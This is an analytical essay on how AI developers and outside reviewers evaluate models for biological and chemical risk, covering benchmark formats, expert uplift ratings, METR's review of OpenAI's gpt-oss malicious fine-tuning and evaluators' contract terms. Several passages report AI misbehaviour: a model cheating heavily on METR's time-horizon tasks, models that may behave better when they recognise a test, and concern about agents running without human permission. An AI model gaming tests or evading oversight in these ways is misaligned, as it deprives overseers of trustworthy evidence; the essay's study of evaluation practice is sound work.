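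Refusals make the comparison with humans harder. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of Astra for approved biology organisations that has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) but refuses less. It refused 9.4% of the Gryphon questions, against 29.2% for Astra, and scored 78.3%, or 85.0% with refusals counted as correct. Both scores fall within the range OpenAI got for Astra by counting refusals as wrong and then as correct.

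For the 33 Deloitte questions, Anthropic compared the model with three groups of people who had answered them in summer 2024: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with a degree in the relevant field, and people with a PhD in it. Testing several groups can expose a bad test, because if the novices did almost as well as the PhDs, the questions would be measuring something other than expertise.

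Dyno provided a much larger comparison group for Anthropic's test of how well Mythos 5.1 predicts and designs RNA sequences. Anthropic describes the 57 participants as coming from the "leading edge" of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. It also calls them "candidates", so they may have been job applicants with good reason to try hard. They had two to three hours for the task. The model had two hours of tool use for each of its eight attempts, and Dyno marked its work against the same rubric. Anthropic has since found other measures that separate recent models better, but it kept its pass marks on the original ones so that the comparison with people remained fair.

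Some tests have no human score for comparison. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 on SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, there was none. SecureBio's researchers, who wrote the questions, guessed that experts would get about 10%, but they may have misjudged how hard other specialists would find them. Opus 4 scored 45%, and the previous model had scored 41%. Anthropic treated the similarity as weak evidence that the model had not improved much, but warned that a series of small improvements could take models past an important threshold unnoticed.

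### One virology test in two formats

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. The questions are meant to be practically relevant and impossible to look up, and many include images. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks like this are easier to interpret than developers' other biology tests because outsiders can usually examine example questions.

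Each question comes with several statements, and more than one may be correct. SecureBio recommends a multiple-response format, in which the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. For o3, OpenAI used a single-answer version, in which the model selects only one. The two formats gave very different impressions of o3's progress over its predecessor, o1:

| Format | o1 | o3 | Human average |
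| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer, which OpenAI ran | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| Multiple response, which SecureBio ran | 35% | 44% | 22.1% |

On OpenAI's version, o3 seems no better at virology than o1. On SecureBio's version, it gets about a quarter more of the questions right.

In a single-answer test, a model can get a question right by recognising one familiar answer, even if it can't judge the other statements. If the next model judges those statements better, its score may not change. In the multiple-response format, one wrong judgement makes the whole answer wrong, so small improvements in each judgement combine to raise the score by more.

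Suppose each question has five statements and a model judges each one independently. If it is right about a statement 81% of the time, it gets the whole question right 0.81⁵ of the time, or about 35%. A model that is right 85% of the time gets 0.85⁵, or about 44%. So an improvement of 4 percentage points on single statements is enough to produce SecureBio's 9-point gap. On real questions the judgments won't be fully independent, since a model that misunderstands an experiment will probably get several statements wrong together.

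*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the single-answer version may have reached saturation, the point at which better models stop getting higher scores. Saturation at 59% would be a little odd, but it could happen if many of the remaining questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. The tie between o3 and o1 could also be due to chance. The standard error of a score p on n questions is the square root of p(1−p)/n, which is 2.6 percentage points for a score of 59% on OpenAI's 350 questions. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.7 points if the results are independent, so o3 could have been several points better than o1 and still have tied with it.

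The 9-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. If SecureBio's set had about 320 questions, the gap is a little over twice its standard error. But the two rows of the table come from different testers and slightly different question sets, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

OpenAI stated that it had used the single-answer format, and it compared o3 with people who had taken the test in that format. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out. But OpenAI did not warn in the card that the easier format might fail to distinguish between good models. OpenAI has since changed its approach. The contents list of its GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum includes a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting".

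It's easy to compare a model's score with the wrong human score. Google DeepMind gave no human results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the comparison added some to show what readers were missing. The human score it used for the virology test came from the multiple-response version, but Gemini had taken the single-answer version, a mismatch the caption acknowledges. The same mismatch would increase o3's lead over the human average from 19 points to 37.

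Even a developer that uses the recommended format can get a different ranking of models by changing its software. Anthropic recently updated its version of the VCT to support newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% under the old version, but they scored 55% and 59% under the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right. If so, a lead of 3 or 4 points in any other card doesn't mean much either.

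A credit to SecureBio therefore means that biosecurity specialists supplied the questions and, presumably, the answer key. It doesn't mean that SecureBio chose the format or the prompts or decided how to count refusals, and, as with the academics who supplied results for Bio-Probe, it doesn't show that SecureBio endorsed the conclusion. Nor does it guarantee that the answer key is correct. Experts averaged only 22.1%, and that average alone doesn't show whether the questions are extremely hard or specialists would dispute some of the answers.

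SecureBio has much more responsibility when it tests a model itself. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. Even then, refusals can make results hard to compare. In another pre-release report, SecureBio compared a new model with older ones on two related tests, covering human pathology and molecular biology. Two of the older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, did better than the new model on the questions they answered, but they refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, and nobody knows how they would have done on those.

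A simple setting can also distort an outside evaluator's result. SecureBio ran its World Class Bio test, which covers very rare expert knowledge, on GPT-6 Astra before release. Infobae reports that on 30 October OpenAI corrected the score in its card from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not.

### ProtocolQA and a change that OpenAI explained

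ProtocolQA, the section of FutureHouse's public benchmark on laboratory procedures, played a part in OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Each question presents a common published procedure with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix it. For o3, OpenAI had already used its own written-answer version, which removes the multiple-choice options so that a model cannot succeed by recognising the right one.

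A test in a new format needs a new expert baseline. For the written version, 19 experts with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience provided one. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%. No version of o3 or o4-mini reached the consensus score, and only a helpful-only version of o3 with web access beat the median. OpenAI warned that even models without web access might have learned from online discussions of the original questions.

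*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* praises OpenAI for explaining this change very clearly. A few months earlier, some of the same researchers had used ProtocolQA as an example of developers changing a published benchmark without a clear explanation. They did so in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting such tests. The later judgement seems fairer, because OpenAI said what it had changed and why, and gave readers a human score for the new version. However, its description of the test doesn't explain how it marked the written answers, even though the change made marking harder.

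### Expert probing

Experts who probe a model themselves can follow up on whatever they find, while a fixed set of questions covers only what its writers thought of. OpenAI did an early version of this with o1. Six biology experts spent a week answering long-form questions about biological risk while conversing with the model, and all six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. Their agreement is impressive, but they were reporting how useful the model felt, and OpenAI had still chosen the questions.

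For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the experts brought their own scenarios. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice materially closer to carrying them out competently. The experts scored the model and noted where it gave real help with a step and where it gave only a summary. OpenAI's account of its outside testing omits the number of experts and the scores they gave.

Anthropic asked for written reports on Opus 4 instead of scores. Deloitte's staff spent three days examining whether the model would help people who have basic training. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic also worked with a single specialist for two days to find out whether the model could help experts develop new threats. The specialist had a helpful-only version of the previous model for comparison,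 which is useful, but Anthropic got no second opinion on either model.

By September 2026 Anthropic's reviewers were using numerical scales. For Mythos 5.1, they rated uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no help beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means specific help that saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means rare insights that few experts could provide. They also rated the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. Anthropic shows each reviewer's rating as a dot on a chart but doesn't say in its discussion how many reviewers were on the panel.

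The biologists gave a median uplift score of 2, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The chemists' three scores average 2 but differ sharply. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, apparently a 3 on the scale, while the third considered it a very weak assistant and gave it 0.

Anthropic doesn't explain the split. The third chemist may have picked a harder problem, since each expert develops a separate scenario, or may have had higher standards or been worse at prompting the model. The cause matters because a determined attacker can learn to write better prompts. Developers could partly distinguish these explanations by having every expert also score a few of the others' conversations. If the chemists agreed about the same conversation, the original disagreement probably came from the scenarios or the prompting.

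It is even harder for experts to judge how useful a model would be to a novice. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. So an expert who corrects a mistake without much thought may overestimate how far a novice would get. An expert may also underestimate the model's usefulness by seeing no value in a basic explanation that a novice badly needs.

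Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by watching less specialised people use the model. Anthropic had some of its science fellows try to design a dangerous agent, and their plans were judged only marginally feasible. Anthropic reports that even they had to draw on their subject knowledge to get useful answers.

The developer also chooses the panel. Someone who has worked in biological defence may notice practical obstacles that an academic virologist would miss, while the virologist may see more of the scientific problems. Scores for two models are easier to compare when the same people give them than when the panels differ, since each person presumably applies the same standard both times. Some of the biologists had already tested Mythos 5, and they rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. But experts may come to expect more from each new model, in which case a flat score could hide an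 improvement.

Experts' opinions strongly influenced Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1. The model passed Anthropic's marks for notable capability on both of Dyno's tests, which were the automated tests most relevant to new biological weapons. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons. It had always described Dyno's tests as early, inconclusive indicators, and it relied heavily on the weaknesses that people had found when they used the model: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, a tendency to misstate the conclusions of published papers, and laboratory plans that ignored practical limits.

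The testers generally used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that those weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version than in the final model. If so, the tests would make the released model look safer than it is. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence, and it kept the extra restrictions on biology it had introduced for Mythos 5.

Another exercise is less consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of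 nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

Both Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and protecting crops is a different task from making a weapon. But Anthropic's threshold concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists, and this exercise tested that more directly than asking experts to rate the model from 0 to 4.

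## What happens when outsiders review a developer's methods?

In a methodology review, outsiders examine how a developer designed its tests, whereas specialists who write questions or rate a model's answers mostly work on tests the developer has already designed. The fullest public record of such a review is for gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. OpenAI and METR, one of the reviewers, each published an account, and the two accounts don't quite match.

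The gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, run them and train them further. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), determined attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, or train them directly to cause harm. After the release, OpenAI could not add safeguards or take the models back. Testing only the released version would therefore miss much of the danger.

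### The experiment under review

OpenAI tried to do what an attacker would do, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected material. The researchers assumed that the attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

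OpenAI's researchers rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. For a biology version, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, some of it made with Gryphon Scientific. For a cyber version, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text.

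The biology version of the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat OpenAI's older model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the others. The cyber version could not complete any attack on an emulated network without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

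OpenAI asked outsiders to review the experiment rather than repeat it. In November 2025, it said it did so because few groups outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for fine-tuning on this scale. It thought an independent attempt probably wouldn't have revealed much about the worst case.

That argument is reasonable, but it only covers the case where the outside team fails. A failed attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous with a tenth of OpenAI's computing power would have shown little, but a successful one would have told OpenAI something very important. A small independent attempt could therefore have been worth making alongside the review. Outsiders have been free to try since the release, but by then nobody could recall the model.

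### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. METR published its account in October 2025, 11 weeks after the release. OpenAI had sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. They could also question the paper's authors in a one-hour session.

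The results and transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the company had maliciously fine-tuned. OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the recommendations, so the reviewers could still influence those experiments. But they commented on the method before seeing how it worked on gpt-oss, the model OpenAI was about to release. METR later read the published paper, and the materials it lists include no transcripts from gpt-oss.

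OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible for OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also covered safeguards.

Fourteen business days is enough to rerun a test, add a data set or rewrite a section of the paper. It is probably not enough for a laboratory trial in which novices attempt a procedure with and without the model. OpenAI might have learned more about its High threshold from such a trial than from another set of questions. METR doesn't say whether it held back any ideas because of the time limit.

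METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider people with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that might, without malicious intent, retrain the model extensively and publish the retrained model.

In the card, OpenAI says it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its methodology. "Validate" is too strong for METR's part. METR recommended improvements and checked what OpenAI had done about them, but it gave no verdict on whether gpt-oss was below High.

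### Counting the recommendations

METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it classified as high-urgency. It sent them to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. Its own tally of what happened to them is as follows:

| Category | Recommended | Implemented | High-urgency | High-urgency and implemented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
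| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

OpenAI followed most of the advice on elicitation but only a third of the suggestions for additional tests.

The tally is 8, but METR also writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of the 17. The extra one is probably METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partially addressed.

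The card has no separate figure for METR, however. Its totals cover all the reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of these, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers labelled high-urgency. METR may have mistaken the 9 for a count of its own recommendations, or OpenAI may have given it the number directly.

These totals also seem inconsistent in another way. If 17 of the 22 recommendations came from METR, the other reviewers can have added only 5, but METR had 6 of the 12 urgent recommendations, which leaves 6 for the others. The totals would be consistent if another reviewer made one of METR's suggestions and considered it urgent when METR didn't, and OpenAI counted it once. OpenAI would then have acted on 9 of METR's 17 and 2 of the remaining 5, for a total of 11. This is only a reconstruction, because OpenAI doesn't say who recommended what.

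The totals are a poor guide to how much the experiment improved, because adding a sentence about the attacker's budget can count as much as adding a new data set. A change listed as "implemented" also doesn't always fix the problem. OpenAI lists clearer expert baselines among its improvements, but its card gives 54% on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while the paper's appendix gives the same figure as the 80th percentile.

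### The flaw in ProtocolQA and the added training data

Three of METR's urgent recommendations involved ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's test on faulty laboratory procedures, which OpenAI had converted to written answers. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA. So whether a model counted as High seemed to depend heavily on this one test.

METR asked OpenAI to check how robust the test was. METR reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. Neither organisation explains what was wrong, how large the error was or who found it. OpenAI says it reran o3 with a blocklist of websites the model may not open, so answers available online may have been part of the problem. The published scores fit this account. In the earlier o3 card, a helpful-only version of the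 model with web access beat the median expert's score of 42%, but no model does in the gpt-oss card.

The flaw had made models look more capable than they were, so fixing it moved their scores further from the High threshold. Following a reviewer's advice here made the release easier to justify. The advice was still good because OpenAI was judging gpt-oss against o3 and needed accurate scores for both.

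OpenAI also responded with a new test, TroubleshootingBench, which it was still using for GPT-6 Astra a year later. Scientists submitted more than 100 protocols for it, roughly twice as many as OpenAI kept. Collecting and checking that many is a lot of work for 14 business days, so OpenAI may well have started before the reviewers asked. o3 fell below the expert threshold on this test too, so its weakness on ProtocolQA probably wasn't specific to that data set.

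METR's second request was for training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA. A model that fails a test without practice might do much better once an attacker has trained it on similar problems. OpenAI took biological protocols from the internet, had o3 introduce errors into them, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. Wallace and colleagues add that this skill was the furthest from expert level in their early experiments.

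Even with this training, gpt-oss did not reach the expert baseline. The training makes its low score stronger evidence, though not conclusive. The errors that o3 invented may be easier to spot than those in a real laboratory. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and that collecting such data takes careful work by domain experts, which is hard to do in a few weeks.

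OpenAI's card describes the purpose of the added data as "to confirm no harmful uplift". METR had classified the recommendation as elicitation, and someone who expects to find no uplift may stop trying too soon. The wording may just be careless, but reviewers working only from documents have few other ways to judge how hard the developer tried.

### A threshold that the reviewers could not see

METR also asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and to justify both those criteria and ProtocolQA's place in the assessment. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests did not measure. On the criteria, it said that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards.

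When METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Testers pre-register a threshold by fixing it before they see the results, so that they can't change it afterwards. But OpenAI didn't tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them, so METR had no way to check that they hadn't changed.

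This was a serious obstacle because the meaning of a score depends on the rule the developer applies to it. For example, on the multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, o3 scored above the 80th percentile of experts (63%) but below their consensus score (80%). METR said that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four tests, so it must have used the lower figure. OpenAI apparently used the higher figure as its bar for Astra in 2026, and by that standard o3 would have passed only two.

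Whether o3 counted as High also depends on how many of the four tests a model has to pass. If it has to pass all of them, o3 was below High whichever figure OpenAI used, but if three are enough, o3 was High by METR's count. Since OpenAI judged gpt-oss largely by comparing it with o3, any doubt about o3 also applies to gpt-oss. OpenAI later treated Astra as High, as a precaution, after it passed three tests from a different set of four.

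There is a fair case for using judgement rather than a fixed rule. No known combination of quiz scores corresponds to the ability to help a novice make a weapon, and a fixed rule could lead to a bad decision when one test turns out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did. Keeping the thresholds from reviewers who have signed non-disclosure agreements is harder to defend, because it's difficult to see how an attacker would benefit if METR knew that OpenAI's threshold was, say, 54% on ProtocolQA.

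METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and not revise them for each new model, but it accepts that this is difficult when new tests are introduced. As a compromise, it suggests that developers regularly share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. Reviewers could then at least confirm that a threshold was set before the result was known. OpenAI asked METR only whether it had stated its reasons for the thresholds clearly, not whether those reasons were valid, so the review would not have settled their validity even if OpenAI had fully complied.

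### What OpenAI declined to do

OpenAI gives public reasons for declining three high-urgency recommendations. None of them appears among METR's six, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

One recommendation was to use best-of-N on every test, meaning that the model produces several candidate answers or actions and the best is chosen, often by the model itself. OpenAI replied that it had done some of these experiments elsewhere and expected little from repeating all the tests. The paper's results partly support this. For cybersecurity, none of the additional methods Wallace and colleagues tried improved results by more than four percentage points. For the tacit knowledge questions, letting several copies of the model vote on the answer didn't help. But neither result concerns ProtocolQA, the test on which extra points mattered most.

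OpenAI did publish more about what happens when a model gets many attempts, which METR had asked for. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts at a hacking challenge as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α). Here p is the chance of success on the first attempt, and α is 1 if attempts are independent and smaller if they resemble one another, in which case each further attempt adds less. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

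Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that the test gave a unique signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. It added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Dropping the test might have made a High classification more likely, because ProtocolQA was the one test on which o3 had fallen short. OpenAI doesn't discuss this in its reply.

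The last of the three concerned attackers who use open and closed models together, for example by putting most questions to a stronger closed model and turning to gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. The reviewer apparently wanted OpenAI to calculate a combined score for this situation. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refused its test questions, which are mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the calculation would give little information about real malicious tasks.

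OpenAI is probably right about the calculation, but it concedes in its answer that the tests couldn't measure a danger specific to open models, which is that they will help where other models refuse. OpenAI also mentions an exception, the Gryphon questions, which closed models sometimes refuse. It could have calculated the combined score for those questions.

According to the card's totals, OpenAI did not carry out 11 recommendations, and it has not publicly explained why for eight of them. METR says that OpenAI privately told it why the company hadn't adopted some of METR's suggestions.

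### SecureBio's own tests of gpt-oss

SecureBio reviewed the method and, as an outside evaluator, also tested gpt-oss with knowledge benchmarks, long biological design tasks, exercises in which the model works as an agent, and manual attempts to get dangerous help. According to the card, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model, and worse than o3 in reliability and depth.

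Wallace and colleagues report results for four of SecureBio's automated tests, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and very rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned models did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. Because gpt-oss can't process images, the virology test used only the 101 questions without images. A score near 50% on 101 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so a lead of that size on the virology test alone could easily be due to chance.

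SecureBio's tests relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning, though not on its test questions. If OpenAI had trained the model badly, SecureBio would have tested the same badly trained model, and its low scores would have seemed to confirm OpenAI's. The review of the fine-tuning method therefore mattered even though another organisation had tested the fine-tuned model.

SecureBio had found gpt-oss somewhat ahead of other open models, so OpenAI needed more evidence for its claim that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance what open models could do. After SecureBio had finished, two new open models appeared, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss and found them competitive. It hadn't fine-tuned the rival models for harm, so the comparison if anything understated their abilities. The comparison is probably sound, but the part of the argument that supported the release came from OpenAI's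 own tests.

### What a review can and can't catch

Reviewers can notice what a plan leaves out. METR, for example, asked OpenAI to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to inability. On the Gryphon long-form questions, the released gpt-oss scores zero because it refuses to answer, but after fine-tuning it beats the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Without the refusal rates, a reader might think the original model knew nothing about the subject.

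Reviewers can also see that the imagined attacker is too weak, that the training data don't match the test, or that an important conclusion depends on a single benchmark. They can do this without expensive computers and early enough for the developer to act.

Errors that appear only when someone runs the test are much harder to find by reading a description of the method. The automatic grader may reject correct answers, or the training may use poor settings, even if the method looks sensible on paper. Transcripts can reveal some of these problems, such as a model finding the answer on a website, but reviewers see only the transcripts the developer provides.

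One of the recommendations concerned the training settings. OpenAI responded by asking its own researchers which settings would give the best performance, and it made changes where necessary. An outsider can't tell from this whether better settings were available. Similarly, METR could ask for more checks on the ProtocolQA flaw, but OpenAI had to run them and report what it found.

Reviewers may also be assessing a slightly different model from the one released. For the published paper, OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card gives results for the released version. OpenAI says the two versions have similar abilities but warns that the numbers aren't exactly comparable.

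### Reviews published in 2026

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it hoped to use methodology review in other areas where outsiders can't practically run the tests or where no outside test exists. The reviews METR has published since then are of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Featured Research* lists two, from March and May 2026, and an earlier one from October 2025. A risk report sets out a company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so METR had to judge the whole argument as well as the tests.

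The March review, by METR (2026), covers Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a disaster through its own misaligned actions. METR saw an unredacted version and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several supporting claims weak. Its main objection was that the tests might miss misbehaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

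In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

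METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that METR shared its conclusion, but this would mislead readers about what METR thought of the report.

Anthropic gave METR information that the public did not have. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this included an internal review of the report, the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and some results from monitoring for faster AI research. This kind of access lets a reviewer check a summary against the material it is based on.

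Other groups have started doing similar work. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of a training mistake and calls for more outside scrutiny of companies' safety evidence.

METR's two reviews in 2026 came later in the process than its work on gpt-oss. Opus 4.6 was already in public use, so METR could improve Anthropic's argument but not the tests that came before the release. METR reached an overall verdict in both reviews, which it hadn't done for gpt-oss. It also published separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised documents, so readers can compare them to see what changed. For gpt-oss, OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the paper and an earlier draft, and METR did.

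## Who pays, who sees what, and who approves publication?

METR removed its comparison of the two gpt-oss drafts because its agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the text before publication. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. Readers can use the excerpts to work out which findings an outsider is free to report.

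### What OpenAI's contracts require

In one contract excerpt, the outsider is a "Supplier" and its findings are "Supplier Work Product". The supplier either keeps the right to use its findings for research or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence, which implies that OpenAI sometimes owns the work. Either way, the use must be non-commercial, and the supplier needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. A firm that builds a new test under such a contract might be unable to sell it to another developer, which would leave the public with one fewer way to compare the two companies' models.

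The definition of confidential information is very broad, covering what the supplier learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the supplier's own findings, and the terms of the agreement. So an evaluator needs permission even to tell readers what restrictions it worked under.

Releasing a model loosens some of these restrictions. Under another excerpt, researchers may publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from a publicly available version. But OpenAI counts each version of a model separately, and it doesn't normally release helpful-only versions. Results from those versions, which tell readers the most about dangerous abilities, can therefore stay confidential after the ordinary model is on sale. Under one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people will need to know how dangerous the model was.

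The parties' names vary between excerpts, so the excerpts probably come from several contracts. OpenAI doesn't say who signed which. The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's review to confidentiality and factual accuracy or set a deadline for OpenAI to respond, though other clauses might.

### How OpenAI has used its right of approval

The passage METR deleted from its gpt-oss report was about OpenAI's criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI asked for the cut because it treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential. METR says it changed none of its conclusions or takeaways, and it disclosed the deletion in a footnote. But readers can't see whether OpenAI changed its account of these criteria between drafts.

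METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 went through a similar review before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or takeaways either. OpenAI lists the report, along with one by Apollo Research on o1 and one by Irregular on GPT-5, as outside work published after a check for confidentiality and accuracy.

By June 2026, METR was explaining these terms more fully. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post for confidential material but not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR reports making no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal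 oversight".

That right mattered in this case because METR didn't trust the results of its own test. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR therefore relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. If those scores weren't public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion based on them.

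OpenAI had little reason to do so because the conclusion was reassuring. The informal understanding would be tested much more severely if METR concluded from confidential information that a model had crossed a threshold and OpenAI disagreed.

### Terms at Anthropic and Google

Some of METR's later work gave companies less control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. They had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

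Each company could still redact non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's private findings, readers would not know. The published report could therefore give too favourable a picture of the industry even if METR described the four remaining companies accurately.

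METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An author who will need a company's help again may apply that standard more strictly to criticism than to praise, although any careful author might leave out such claims.

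The best evidence about Anthropic's terms is that METR published its critical review of the February report on automated research, although Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review. Anthropic either couldn't prevent publication or chose not to. METR also published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, although Anthropic's executive summary mentioned only "external testing".

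Google DeepMind often doesn't name the outsiders it works with, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies. An exception is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which studies how to audit such companies and worked with Google on a pilot in August 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of work in the field, explains how the pilot worked. An evaluator normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers in readable form, so the developer could copy them and train a later model on the answers. To prevent this, Google and AVERI used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the operator can't read. Both sides approved the code in advance. They then put Google's model and AVERI's encrypted questions into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and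 grade the results.

AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the report confirming what the enclave had run. The test also used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that fits on one chip. The pilot made it safer to run a secret test, but AVERI's report to Google was confidential and neither side published the model's score, so the public learned nothing from it about Gemini's safety.

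### Three kinds of access

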